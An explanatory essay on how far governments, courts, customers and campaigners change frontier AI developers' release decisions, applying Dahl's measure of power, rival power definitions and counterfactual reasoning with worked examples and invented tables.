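# How much external pressure changes frontier AI developers' release decisions

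## What a release decision is, and who tries to influence it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Once a model works, its developer has to decide when to offer it, in which countries, to which customers and with which features. Governments, customers, campaigners and others try to influence those decisions. Developers sometimes do what these outsiders ask, but they may have been about to do it anyway.

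In June 2026, for instance, OpenAI put off the general launch of its GPT-5.6 models after the US government asked it to begin with a small group of partners. OpenAI attributed the limited launch to this request in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), but also said it wanted a "phased release" partly because tests could not capture every way people might use Sol, the strongest of the models. If OpenAI would have started small anyway, the request may have changed little besides who was in the first group. The request kept the models from the public for thirteen days if OpenAI would otherwise have opened them to everyone on 26 June.

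### What counts as a release decision

A release decision is a choice about whether, when, where, to whom and with which features a company makes a model available, or a choice to withdraw one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from most closed to most open. At the first level, nobody outside the developer can use the model, and the public may not know it exists. The second is gradual or staged release. With hosted access, people use the model through a website or app that the developer runs. With access through an API (application programming interface), other companies' software can call the model, which still runs on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. If a model is downloadable, anyone can copy and run its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A fully open release adds the training data and the other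 components.

Staged release means giving a model first to a limited group, or in a limited form, and widening access later. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. The term now covers two practices that *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) treats separately. A developer may offer a model through an API first and publish the weights later, if it is confident that the risk is small. Or it may never publish the weights and gradually let more customers use the model on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

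Outside pressure can still change a hosted release after launch, because the developer can cut off access the day a regulator objects. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall those copies. Solaiman recounts that in 2022 Stability AI planned to offer hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked twelve days into the hosted release. After that, no outside demand could have restored the slower schedule.

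Companies also decide country by country and feature by feature. A model may reach Europe months after the United States, or never, which counts as a non-release there. It may launch without its voice mode or with stricter safeguards on one subject. Sometimes a company turns the same model into two products, and an outsider may object to only one of them. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic designed Fable for the general public and lifted some safeguards in Mythos, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

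Withdrawal means removing a model that people already use. In a routine withdrawal, called retirement, a company shuts down an old model after replacing it with a newer one. Users who depend on the old model may still fight to keep it.

### Decisions that are easy to mistake for releases

Arguments about outside influence on releases often rely on decisions that aren't release decisions. When OpenAI paused some of its training work in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed the pause alongside two measures that are release decisions, slowing the release of some models and releasing models first to select partners. A training pause may delay a launch months later, or the company may make up the time, so anyone citing the pause as evidence about releases has to show that a launch date changed.

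OpenAI's procedures, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), similarly distinguish three stages: research, in which staff train and test a model in sealed-off environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which people outside the company get access. Employees can use a model daily long before anyone decides whether to release it.

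Contracts and usage policies are easier to confuse with release decisions. A contract sets what one customer gets and on what terms, while a usage policy sets what customers may do with a model they already have. A company can turn down a military contract, or forbid the use of its model in political campaigning, without changing any model's launch date.

Agreeing to outside inspection is also different from deciding whether to release a model. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal models, source code and monitoring systems, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced it to agree. The evidence quoted for this is weak, since OpenAI wrote that the work would "support" commitments it had made at the White House. Even if ITPro is right, the agreement is evidence that pressure affects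 inspection, which may matter a good deal for safety, but not that it affects release decisions.

### Who decides inside the company

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs before deployment. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update for that year's Paris AI summit that the committee has the authority to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

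OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and EU law, commits it not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless it adds safeguards that bring the risk down. For EU purposes, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees these risks. The same model therefore faces different legal duties and a different board in the US and the EU, which can lead to different launch dates even if no official intervenes.

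Anthropic works under its Responsible Scaling Policy, rules it wrote for itself on catastrophic risk, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the company's risk report when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Earlier versions of the policy implied that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment, though Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

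These procedures can delay a model without outside pressure. OpenAI attributes its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 to its own safety standards. So when a delay follows an official's request, an internal review may have been going to delay the model anyway. A request may also succeed only because it gives more influence to staff who already wanted to wait, in which case neither the request nor the staff would have been enough alone.

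In all these arrangements, the developer makes the final choice. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulating bodies, instead of developers, administer the tiers of access to a model. For now, outsiders mostly have to try to influence the developer's decision.

### What outsiders can do

External pressure is an act by someone outside the company meant to change a release decision. Different parties use very different means.

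| Who presses | What they can do | Does refusing break the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Ban a model or feature, fine the company, make a launch depend on a licence | Yes, once a binding decision is in force |
| Governments as security authorities | Restrict exports, review a model before launch, ask for a delay | Yes for an order, no for a request |
| Courts | Forbid a company to offer a product, award damages | Yes |
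| Rights holders, such as publishers and artists | Sue, demand payment or removal | Only if a court or an existing law backs the demand |
| Business customers | Set conditions for buying, move to a rival | No, unless the company has already signed a contract |
| Individual users | Cancel subscriptions, complain, petition | No |
| Campaigners and the press | Publicise, protest, organise boycotts, lobby officials | No |

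These parties also exert influence through one another. Campaigners cannot bind a company themselves but may persuade a regulator to do so, and courts act only when somebody brings a case. ITPro reported that the state of California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging dozens of incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit like that puts pressure on a company well before any judgment, through legal costs, bad publicity and the prospect of handing over internal documents.

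External pressure doesn't always favor caution. Business customers usually want a new model sooner, and users who have grown attached to an old one want the company to keep it running. Counting only delays would miss both kinds of pressure.

A rival's launch may well lead a company to release earlier, possibly more often than any regulator causes a delay. But the rival is trying to win customers, not to influence another company's release date, so rivalry is an ordinary reason for dates to change, like a shortage of computing power or a bug found late in testing.

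### Orders and requests

Developers are legally required to follow a government order but not a request, though refusing a request may still hurt them. The US government used both within two weeks in June 2026. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and later that month it asked OpenAI for a limited launch.

News reports often blur requests and orders, so counting orders from headlines would give too high a number. Mint's *US grows anxious over AI, orders Sam Altman to delay GPT 5.6* says in its text that the government "asked". Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* describes a review process that companies enter voluntarily, but also describes OpenAI as needing permission to leave it.

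Still, the journalists have a point, because a request from a government that can also issue orders differs from a request from a newspaper columnist. The government that made the request to OpenAI had just used an order against Anthropic, a direct competitor. OpenAI's employees reportedly worried that this action might affect their own launches, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly told them that the company had to work with officials' input even where it disagreed.

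An order still leaves a company some choice in how to comply. The June order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Engadget reported that it did so to be sure of complying. American users lost access because of both the order and the way Anthropic chose to comply.

Some arrangements fall between an order and a request. In September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It creates no new legal requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that breaks its commitments risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure, but not a penalty under the accord.

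### What would have happened otherwise

To find out whether pressure made a difference, one has to compare what the company did with what it would have done without the pressure. The second course of events is called the counterfactual, and it is unobserved. For example, if I ask a shopkeeper to close at six and the shop always closes at six, my request made no difference. The political scientist Robert Dahl used this comparison to measure power, as the difference between the probability of an action with the pressure and its probability without it.

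A company's own account of its reasons is limited evidence of whether outside pressure changed a release decision. A developer that had always planned to start small can present the plan as cooperation with officials, and one that gave in to pressure can present the change as prudence. Axios noted that by August 2026 the frontier companies had all adopted the word "pacing", which can describe a slower launch no matter who wanted it. Complaints are somewhat better evidence, because a company has less reason to invent them. Altman publicly objected to "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. His objection suggests that OpenAI would have handled the choice of partners differently if left alone, but it doesn't show whether the company would have launched to everyone at once.

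When pressure does affect a release, the size of the effect can vary. Pressure can change the decision itself, so that a country never gets the model or the public gets an altered one. It can delay a decision that then goes ahead as planned. Or it can change only how the company describes what it was already doing. One episode may involve more than one of these effects. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, after what looks like a short delay. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government. If some of those changes altered the model or its safeguards, the government's request did more than delay the launch.

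The evidence could show that pressure has a large influence overall, if companies under pressure regularly drop plans that similar companies carry out when no one pressures them. It could show a small influence, if delays and withdrawals are about as common whether or not anyone demands them. Or the influence could depend on who applies the pressure and what they want changed. For example, a security order might shut off a model within a day while a boycott of the same company has no effect, and a regulator who can easily delay a launch might be unable to prevent it.

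## Power as a difference between two probabilities

Dahl's measure of power, published in *The Concept of Power* in 1957, is based on the working idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise have done. Dahl illustrated this with two people who give orders to traffic. One stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so anyway, and most people would think the speaker mad for claiming power over them. The other, a police officer at an intersection where most cars go straight ahead, orders the drivers to turn, and they turn.

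Both speakers got complete obedience, so counting obeyed commands would rate them equally. Dahl recognized that distinguishing the two speakers is close to distinguishing a cause from a coincidence, and he deliberately avoided the philosophical dispute about what a cause is.

### Base, means, scope and amount

Dahl thought a statement such as "the President has power over Congress" was true but not very useful. A fuller statement that A has power over B would specify four things. The base of power is whatever A can draw on, such as the President's veto or the right to hand out government posts. The means is what A does with the base, such as threatening a veto. The scope is the set of B's responses that A can affect, such as passing or killing a bill. The amount is how much A's act changes the chance of a given response.

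When a regulator presses a frontier developer, its base might be the legal authority to impose fines, and its means might be a letter threatening one. The scope might be only the launch date in one country. A regulator with a strong base can still have little effect if it never uses that base, or if the company cares more about the launch than about the fine.

To define the amount, Dahl wrote w for A's act and x for B's response. P(x | w) is the probability that B does x given that A does w. The amount of power, M (from *Macht*, the German for power), is then:

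M = P(x | w) − P(x | not w)

The first term is p1, and the second is p2, the baseline probability. Dahl's example was a President who appeals on national television for a tax increase. If the Senate votes for the increase with probability 0.4 after an appeal and 0.1 without one, M is 0.3. The President has considerable power even though the appeal will probably fail.

In another of Dahl's examples, a student named Jones has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a long book, *The Great Transformation*, over the holidays. The chance stays at 1 in 100 if Dahl politely suggests reading it, but rises to 99 in 100 if he threatens to fail Jones for not doing so. The polite suggestion has an M of 0 and the threat an M of 0.98, though the teacher, the student and the book are the same. Similarly, a government's record with polite requests may be weak evidence of what its orders would achieve.

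Dahl added two conditions that rule out some claims before anyone estimates a probability. First, A's act has to come before B's response. He imagined a company president whose senior staff immediately obey every announcement, but the head of sales turns out to have proposed each policy to the president beforehand. Second, A and B have to be connected in some way. An open letter that nobody at the company reads or hears about can't have delayed its launch.

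If p1 and p2 are equal, M is 0 and A has no power over that response. M reaches its maximum of 1 when B always does x after A's act and never does it otherwise. M is negative when A's act makes x less likely, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the boy reliably goes swimming instead. A campaign against a launch would have negative power if it made the company's leaders more determined to go ahead. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, called this a spite reaction and noted that a clever A could exploit it by ordering the opposite of what A wants. This would presumably work only until B noticed.

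Suppose a regulator's request raises the chance that a company delays a launch from 0.3 to 0.8. The amount of power is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the regulator made the same request before a hundred such launches, about 80 delays would follow, but about 30 would have happened anyway. Crediting the regulator with all 80 would overstate its effect by about 60%. The chance that the request was needed for a particular one of the 80 delays is a different quantity, which statisticians call the probability of necessity.

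### When two actors can be ranked

Under Dahl's conditions, M can rank regulators, customers and campaign groups against one another only if they are comparable, and so are their means, the people they act on and the responses they want. In his example, Dahl could get ten students to attend a Friday afternoon examination when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl saw no sensible way to say whether he or the police had more power, because no valid formula combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into one number.

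When two people differ only in how much they can change the probability of an outcome, the one who can change it more has more power. Dahl supposed that the chance of two-thirds of Democratic senators backing federal aid to education was 0.6, and that nothing he did would change it. If the majority leader, Lyndon Johnson, could raise it to 0.8, Johnson had more power over those senators on that issue than Dahl did.

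No general rule determines which cases are comparable. Dahl left the term undefined and said that researchers must choose based on what they want to find out. But he thought some choices were poor, such as one made in a well-known study of a Southern city. The researchers asked local leaders whom they would pick to decide on a project, without saying what kind of project, and inferred that a few people at the top ran the city. If they had asked separately about taxes, schools and new industry, they might have found different people at the top for each issue.

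Release decisions vary at least as much. Suppose one government has an M of 0.5 over whether a voice feature launches in its own country, and another has an M of 0.3 over whether a model launches anywhere. Few people would call the first government more powerful, despite its higher M. Ranking the two requires a judgment about how much a national feature launch matters relative to a worldwide model launch. It makes more sense to compare governments' influence on delays of similar kind and length, though this leaves fewer cases to study.

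### Ranking 34 senators

Dahl and two colleagues, James March and D. Nasatir, tried out the measure on the United States Senate. They chose the 34 senators who held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954 and set out to rank their influence on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy.

Before a vote, a senator can work for a bill, work against it or do nothing. Let F, A and N stand for the chance that the Senate passes the bill in each of these cases. The senator's power when supporting a bill is F − N, and the power when opposing one is N − A. Dahl added the two together:

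(F − N) + (N − A) = F − A

The baseline, N, cancels out. This helped the researchers, because nobody had recorded what each senator did before each vote, and reconstructing eight years of that activity looked hopeless. They had only the roll calls, the official lists of who voted which way, so they treated a senator's vote as a sign of what the senator had done beforehand. Because a vote is either for or against, this method could not distinguish senators who had done nothing beforehand from those who had fought hard.

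The researchers ranked the senators by comparing them in pairs. They measured how much more often a bill passed when the first senator favored it than when he opposed it, once for bills the second senator supported and once for bills the second senator opposed. They then did the same for the second senator. The first ranked higher only if his difference was larger both times. This is usually equivalent to checking which senator the Senate sided with more often when the two disagreed. The 34 senators made 561 possible pairs, of which the researchers tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for tax and economic policy.

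Dahl found that the results roughly matched what observers of the Senate expected. Senator George, whom nearly every seasoned observer considered the most powerful member, ranked in the top group on both foreign policy and taxes. Senator McCarran ranked last on foreign policy but in the top group on taxes, which supports Dahl's insistence that a claim about power must name its scope.

The measure had a serious flaw, however, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A senator might take no position on any bill, guess how the majority will vote and vote the same way. If the guesses are always right, every bill the senator votes for passes and every bill the senator votes against fails. F is then 1 and A is 0, so the senator gets the highest possible score despite being under the Senate's power and having none over it.

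A satellite is a chameleon who always votes as one particular person does. Dahl's hypothetical example was Senator Hoey, though he stressed that he had no evidence that Hoey was one. If Hoey had always voted as Senator George did, the two would have ranked equally in power, even if Hoey had never changed another senator's vote.

In principle, a researcher who can identify the chameleon's votes should count them as inaction, leave them out and estimate power from the bills on which the senator really tried to change the outcome. But this requires observations of senators before the vote, which the researchers lacked. Dahl asked where such records would exist if they hardly exist for the Senate.

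Dahl ended with an imagined argument between a theorist and a hard-nosed empirical researcher. The researcher proposes replacing the single idea of power with separate measures, Power 1, Power 2 and so on, one for each kind of data. The theorist replies that a clear definition is worth keeping even when nobody can apply it fully, because it shows how a makeshift measure falls short. Among Dahl's early critics, Macrae and Price (1959) reviewed his concept two years later in *Scale positions and "power" in the senate*, emphasizing how hard it is to measure.

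### The chameleon in release decisions

The same error can arise when officials press AI companies. Suppose a company plans ten launches and privately decides to delay four because of its own test results. Officials hear of these decisions through their regular contacts with the company, then publicly ask for a delay in those four cases and say nothing about the other six.

| Launches | Company's private decision | What officials do | Outcome |
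|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Delay | Ask for a delay | Delay |
| 6 | Launch on time | Nothing | Launch on time |

An outsider sees a delay after every request and no delay without one. On that record, p1 is 1, p2 is 0 and M is 1, the highest possible value. But suppose the company would have ignored any request that went against its plans. It would have delayed the same four launches whether the officials had asked for no delays all year or ten. The chance of a delay is then 0.4 with or without pressure, so the true M is 0.

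Even if the officials kept to this habit through a thousand launches, the apparent M would still be 1. Dahl's timing condition would also appear to be met, since each request comes before the company announces its delay. Detecting the error requires knowing when the company made its decision, which is usually private.

The same pattern can arise even if the officials in this example aren't trying to look powerful. A developer might share an alarming test result with a government, and both might conclude that the release should be delayed. The test result would then explain both the government's request and the delay, even if neither side had influenced the other. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 could be such a case, since the company gave its own reasons for starting small.

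The data could also include a satellite, an actor that follows an influential one. A campaign group that calls for a delay the day after every official request would have the same record as the officials. If the officials have real influence, the group will appear to have it too.

A record can also understate M. Suppose that officials make requests only about launches the company is determined to go through with, and that each request raises the chance of a delay from 0.1 to 0.5. They make no requests about launches the company already has doubts about, and the company delays half of those by itself. Delays are then equally common with and without a request, so the apparent M is 0, although the true M of the requests is 0.4. One has to know how officials choose their cases to tell whether a record overstates or understates M.

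### Rival definitions

In 1964, the political scientist Riker compared five mathematical definitions of power and concluded that they had very little in common.

| Definition | What counts as power | Can everyone's power be zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley and Shubik | The chance of casting the deciding vote | No |
| March | The ability to narrow the range of possible outcomes | No |
| Dahl | The change in the probability of another's action | Yes |
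| Cartwright | The strongest push one person can give another, minus the resistance it arouses | Yes |
| Karlsson | The gap between the best and worst reward one person can give another | Yes |

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, and Martin Shubik, an economist, defined a measure of power for voting bodies. They considered every order in which the members could join the supporters of a proposal. In each order one member, the pivot, supplies the vote that turns a losing group into a winning one. With n members there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). If a member is the pivot in m of them, that member's power is m/n!.

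In one of Riker's examples, three voters have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a majority wins. The voter with 50 votes is the pivot in four of the six possible orders, and each of the others is the pivot in one, so their powers are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The voter with 49 votes has no more power than the voter with one, because each needs the largest voter's support to win.

Shapley and Shubik's index would suit a company board that settles launches by vote. It gives a regulator, who has no vote on the board, zero power even if one letter from the regulator would change a director's mind. Dahl's measure would count this influence, but it can miss how a group reaches its decisions. Riker imagined three people with equal chances of determining an outcome and no influence over one another. Each has a power of 1/3 on Shapley and Shubik's definition, but zero power over the others on Dahl's.

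Riker traced the disagreement back to two ideas of cause. The first resembles a recipe, in that A causes B if people can produce B by producing A. It takes other conditions for granted. For example, a monopolist can raise a product's price by restricting supply, but only if demand holds up. The second covers everything necessary and sufficient for the result, including the state of demand. Riker placed Dahl's definition nearer to the recipe and warned that studies of this kind are unlikely to explain an outcome fully. Riker admitted wanting to banish the concept of power altogether, but settled for asking that each definition make clear which idea of cause it relies on.

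The question of how much pressure changes release decisions is about what happens when somebody applies pressure and everything else stays the same, so a recipe is close to what is needed. But Riker's warning limits how widely a result applies. A request might raise the chance of a delay by 0.5 at a company where half the safety staff already want to wait, and by almost nothing at one where nobody does. An M estimated at the first company would be a poor guide to the second.

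Wittman (1976), in *Various Concepts of Power Equivalence Among Ostensibly Unrelated Approaches*, answered Riker by arguing that several of the rival definitions are equivalent, although they look different. Wittman did not intend this to refute Riker's other points, and granted that different approaches to voting power produce different numbers.

### Costs and luck

Two regulators may have the same M because both raise the chance of a delay by 0.5, even if one sends a short letter and the other litigates for three years. Harsanyi (1962) argued in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* that an adequate measure must also include the cost to A of acquiring and using the power, and the cost to B of refusing. The cost of refusing, which is usually higher for an order than for a request, measures B's incentive to give in.

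These costs help explain why M is high or low, and they matter to anyone deciding whether to apply pressure. Measuring power still requires comparing p1 with p2, because an expensive threat can fail to change what a company does. Harsanyi also proposed a different measure, based on game theory, for cases where each side can pressure the other. Governments and AI developers are often in this position because a developer can lobby against a rule or threaten to keep a product out of a country.

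The political philosopher Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) reports that he defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. For an actor who wants x, luck is therefore Dahl's p2 and decisiveness is M. The regulator who raises the chance of a delay from 0.3 to 0.8 has a luck of 0.3 and a decisiveness of 0.5. The officials who asked only for delays that were already coming had high luck and a decisiveness of zero.

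Barry used the word power for something broader, the range of opposition an actor can overcome. A regulator that can delay only launches the company cares little about is less powerful, in this sense, than one that can also stop a launch the company is counting on for the year. A single value of M doesn't measure this range. Measuring it requires values for reluctant companies as well as willing ones, and a history of mostly easy requests may not contain them. An actor can also be lucky because it shares interests with a powerful one. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier, but not more powerful.

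The political scientist Keith Dowding extended Barry's idea to whole groups. He called business owners in capitalist societies systematically lucky, because politicians who want to be re-elected protect the economy without being asked. Lukes and Haglund object that an advantage which recurs year after year can't be put down to chance. Politicians look after business partly because they know what investors would do otherwise, and earlier political choices put investors in that position. In their view, calling the result luck makes a political arrangement look like fate.

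### Options that never come up

An actor may have power in Barry's sense without using it, whereas Dahl's measure starts from an act. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that much power works without any visible act. According to Parietti (2015), *On the Concept of Power*, they argued that dominant actors can keep unwelcome options off the agenda, so that nobody ever decides on them. Steven Lukes later added that power can shape what people believe their options are, so they may never want what they are denied.

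Suppose a regulator can fine companies for launching a voice feature without a safety assessment. A developer expects the fine and drops the feature from its launch plans before the regulator contacts it. Political scientists call this an anticipated reaction. The feature would be missing whether or not the regulator sent a letter, so P(x | w) and P(x | not w) are both 1. M is therefore 0, even though the regulator may be the only reason the country has no voice feature.

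Dahl's formula can handle this case if w stands for passing the law instead of sending a letter. If the company would have left out the feature with probability 0.2 without the law, then M is 0.8. The law made a large difference, even though a letter would have made none. The 0.2 is hard to estimate because there may be no similar company in a similar country without such a law. Anyone who studies only requests and responses will tend to underrate governments with long-standing legal authority.

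The argument about shaping beliefs is harder to settle. If everyone in a company assumes that new models go to the United States first, it is unclear whether an outsider caused this or it simply suits the company. Dowding warned against assuming that people who fail to get what they want must have powerful opponents, since groups often fail because they can't organize. Lukes and Haglund answer that powerful people often cause the failure to organize, citing American employers, who face little legal risk when they punish workers for forming a union. Either explanation could be right in a given case, and deciding between them again requires judging what would have happened otherwise.

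Parietti's more basic objection is that Dahl's definition is circular. "Can" here means "has the power to", so the definition amounts to saying that A has power if A has the power to get B to act. The formula for M avoids the word "can", but Parietti would answer that it then only detects power and does not define it. That may be a serious defect for someone who wants to know what power is, but detecting power is enough for estimating how often pressure changes a launch.

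### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) uses Dahl's scheme to propose an index of how power is distributed among the groups that shape AI. It starts with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. In its diagram, each arrow from one group to another represents a relationship of power, and a pair of groups can have arrows in both directions.

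Kim and colleagues describe each relationship by a vector with six entries: bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A and cost to B. The first four come from Dahl, though he called degree "amount", meaning the extent to which A can change the probability that B takes a given action. The two costs follow Harsanyi. The number of arrows indirectly captures how many actors A can influence. When a government presses a frontier developer, for example, the means might be a new law, the scope might be the launch of a model, and the degree might be the resulting change in the probability of a launch.

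Kim and colleagues narrow Dahl's idea by adopting a later definition, from a textbook Dahl wrote with Bruce Stinebrickner, which requires B's action to move in the direction A wants. A campaign that backfired would have negative power by the 1957 formula but no power in the index. They also focus on power that one actor exercises over another, though they say others could extend the framework to cover the objections of Bachrach, Baratz and Lukes.

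The cost to B still needs a consistent definition. Kim and colleagues describe it in one place as the cost of complying with A's demand and in another as the cost of refusing. A developer asked to delay a launch loses sales if it complies and may be fined if it refuses. A high cost of complying makes a delay less likely, while a high cost of refusing makes it more likely, so an index that mixed up the two would be hard to interpret.

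Their first sketch of the four groups also shows how easily "degree" can be used in another sense. They write that the actions civil society can bring about in other groups have a high degree of influence if civil society succeeds, which describes how much a successful campaign matters. By their own definition, degree would be how much the campaign raises the chance of success, and that increase could be tiny.

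Kim and colleagues recommend turning the framework into numbers with the Delphi method, which gathers expert judgment over several anonymous rounds. The organizers would begin with an open discussion of what the index should capture, then ask experts which groups to include, what to measure for each part of the vector and where to find the data. After each round, the experts would see a summary of the answers and could revise their own, until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity matters more than usual here because the participants have power over one another. For example, a campaigner may be reluctant to openly contradict a well-known professor or an executive.

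The method can be used on a large scale for questions about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The experts rated risks and said who should be responsible for reducing them, but they did not estimate anyone's power.

Kim and colleagues propose their index but do not measure it. They focus on the theoretical framework, the first of ten steps in the standard handbook for building such indices. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published results for the index. Another framework, *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), treats AI systems as one of four actors in society, alongside the state, enterprises and the people. It also leaves the detailed study of particular pairs of actors to later work.

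Even a finished index might not solve the problem of the chameleon. To estimate a government's power over a developer, an expert has to guess what the developer would have done without pressure. Most experts would base that guess on the same public record of requests and delays that misled the observer of the ten launches. People who worked at the company when it made its decisions would know more, but they might not be free to answer.

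## The data a counterfactual estimate needs

Dahl's M compares how often a company delays a launch when officials ask for a delay with how often it delays when they don't. Anyone with a complete list of launches and requests could calculate both frequencies. But the difference between them equals the effect of a request only if the launches officials ask about are otherwise like the ones they don't. Officials ask about the launches that worry them, so the two groups usually differ.

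### Two possible outcomes for every launch

Statisticians describe this problem by giving each launch two potential outcomes: what the company does if officials ask for a delay, and what it does if they don't. The effect of a request on that launch is the difference between the two. Only one outcome happens, so nobody can observe the effect on a single launch.

Averages over many launches are easier to estimate. Let q1 be the share of launches that companies would delay if officials asked about every launch, and q2 the share they would delay if officials never asked. The average effect of asking is q1 − q2. An ordinary record gives p1, the share of delays among launches that attracted a request, and p2, the share among launches that didn't. These match q1 and q2 if requests are as good as random, which statisticians call exogeneity. They don't match if a confounder affects both the chance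 of a request and the chance of a delay.

The most obvious confounder is how dangerous the model is. A dangerous model attracts requests and also makes the company cautious. In these invented figures, officials ask about most of the models with alarming test results and few of the others:

| Test results | Officials | Launches | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Ask for a delay | 40 | 28 |
| Alarming | Say nothing | 10 | 6 |
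| Unremarkable | Ask for a delay | 10 | 2 |
| Unremarkable | Say nothing | 40 | 4 |

Companies delay 30 of the 50 launches with a request and 10 of the 50 without one, so M appears to be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. But among models with alarming results, companies delay 70% after a request and 60% without one. Among the other models, they delay 20% and 10%. A request therefore raises the delay rate by only 0.1 in either group. The remaining 0.3 arises because officials mostly ask about models with alarming results, which companies were likely to delay anyway.

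This confounder was probably present in June 2026. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the US government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. That capability also gave OpenAI its own reason to be careful.

Rivals' launch dates can bias an estimate in the other direction. A competitor's powerful new model may alarm officials into making requests and also lead the company to hurry its own launch. Requests would then coincide with fast launches and look less effective than they are.

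A shortage of computing power can make requests look more effective than they are. A company without enough chips to serve everyone may prefer to start with a small group. If officials hear of the shortage, they may ask for a small first group because they expect little resistance. A shortage that no outsider hears of makes the data noisier but doesn't bias the estimate.

If a launch slips by three months because the software isn't ready, officials have three more months to object. Late models will therefore receive more requests than models released on time, even if no request ever delayed a release.

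A researcher can reduce these biases by comparing only launches that were similar in danger, competition, computing power and readiness. That requires knowing how each launch looked to the company at the time, including test results it may never have published.

### The probability of necessity

M describes a whole class of launches. Someone who asks whether one particular request caused one particular delay needs the probability of necessity. Given that officials asked and the company delayed, this is the probability that the company would not have delayed without the request. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, gave the definition in 1999. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, worked out how closely frequencies can pin it down. If requests are as good as random and p1 is larger than p2, it lies between these limits:

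(p1 − p2) / p1 and min(p1, 1 − p2) / p1

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. If a regulator's request raises the chance of a delay from 0.3 to 0.8, the lower limit is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the upper limit is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

The frequencies leave a range because they don't reveal how often pressure backfires. Each of a hundred launches belongs to one of four types, depending on what the company would do with and without a request. Many mixtures of types produce 80 delays if officials always ask and 30 if they never do. These are the two extremes:

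| The company would delay the launch | Pressure never backfires | Pressure backfires as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| With or without a request | 30 | 10 |
| Only with a request | 50 | 70 |
| Only without a request | 0 | 20 |
| In neither case | 20 | 0 |

If pressure never backfires, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, then 50 of the 80 delays would not have happened without the request, and the probability of necessity is exactly 62.5%. If pressure backfires as often as the frequencies allow, the count rises to 70 of the 80, or 87.5%. Backfiring raises the figure because each delay that a request prevents must be offset by another that a request causes.

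Courts have often treated a doubled risk as the threshold for holding someone responsible. Tian and Pearl showed that, if there is no confounding, this is a cautious reading of the "more probable than not" standard, because the probability of necessity must be above one half when p1 is more than twice p2. The regulator meets this threshold, since 0.8 is more than twice 0.3.

The probability of necessity can be high even when M is tiny. If a campaign group's letters raise the chance of a delay from 0 to 0.02, M is 0.02 and the next letter will almost certainly fail. But if a delay does follow a letter, the letter was necessary, because the company never delays without one. If a regulator's request raises the chance from 0.6 to 0.9, M is 0.3, but the probability that the request was necessary for a given delay is only between 0.33 and 0.44, so the company would probably have delayed anyway.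 M is useful for deciding whether to apply pressure, while the probability of necessity is useful for assigning credit or blame afterwards.

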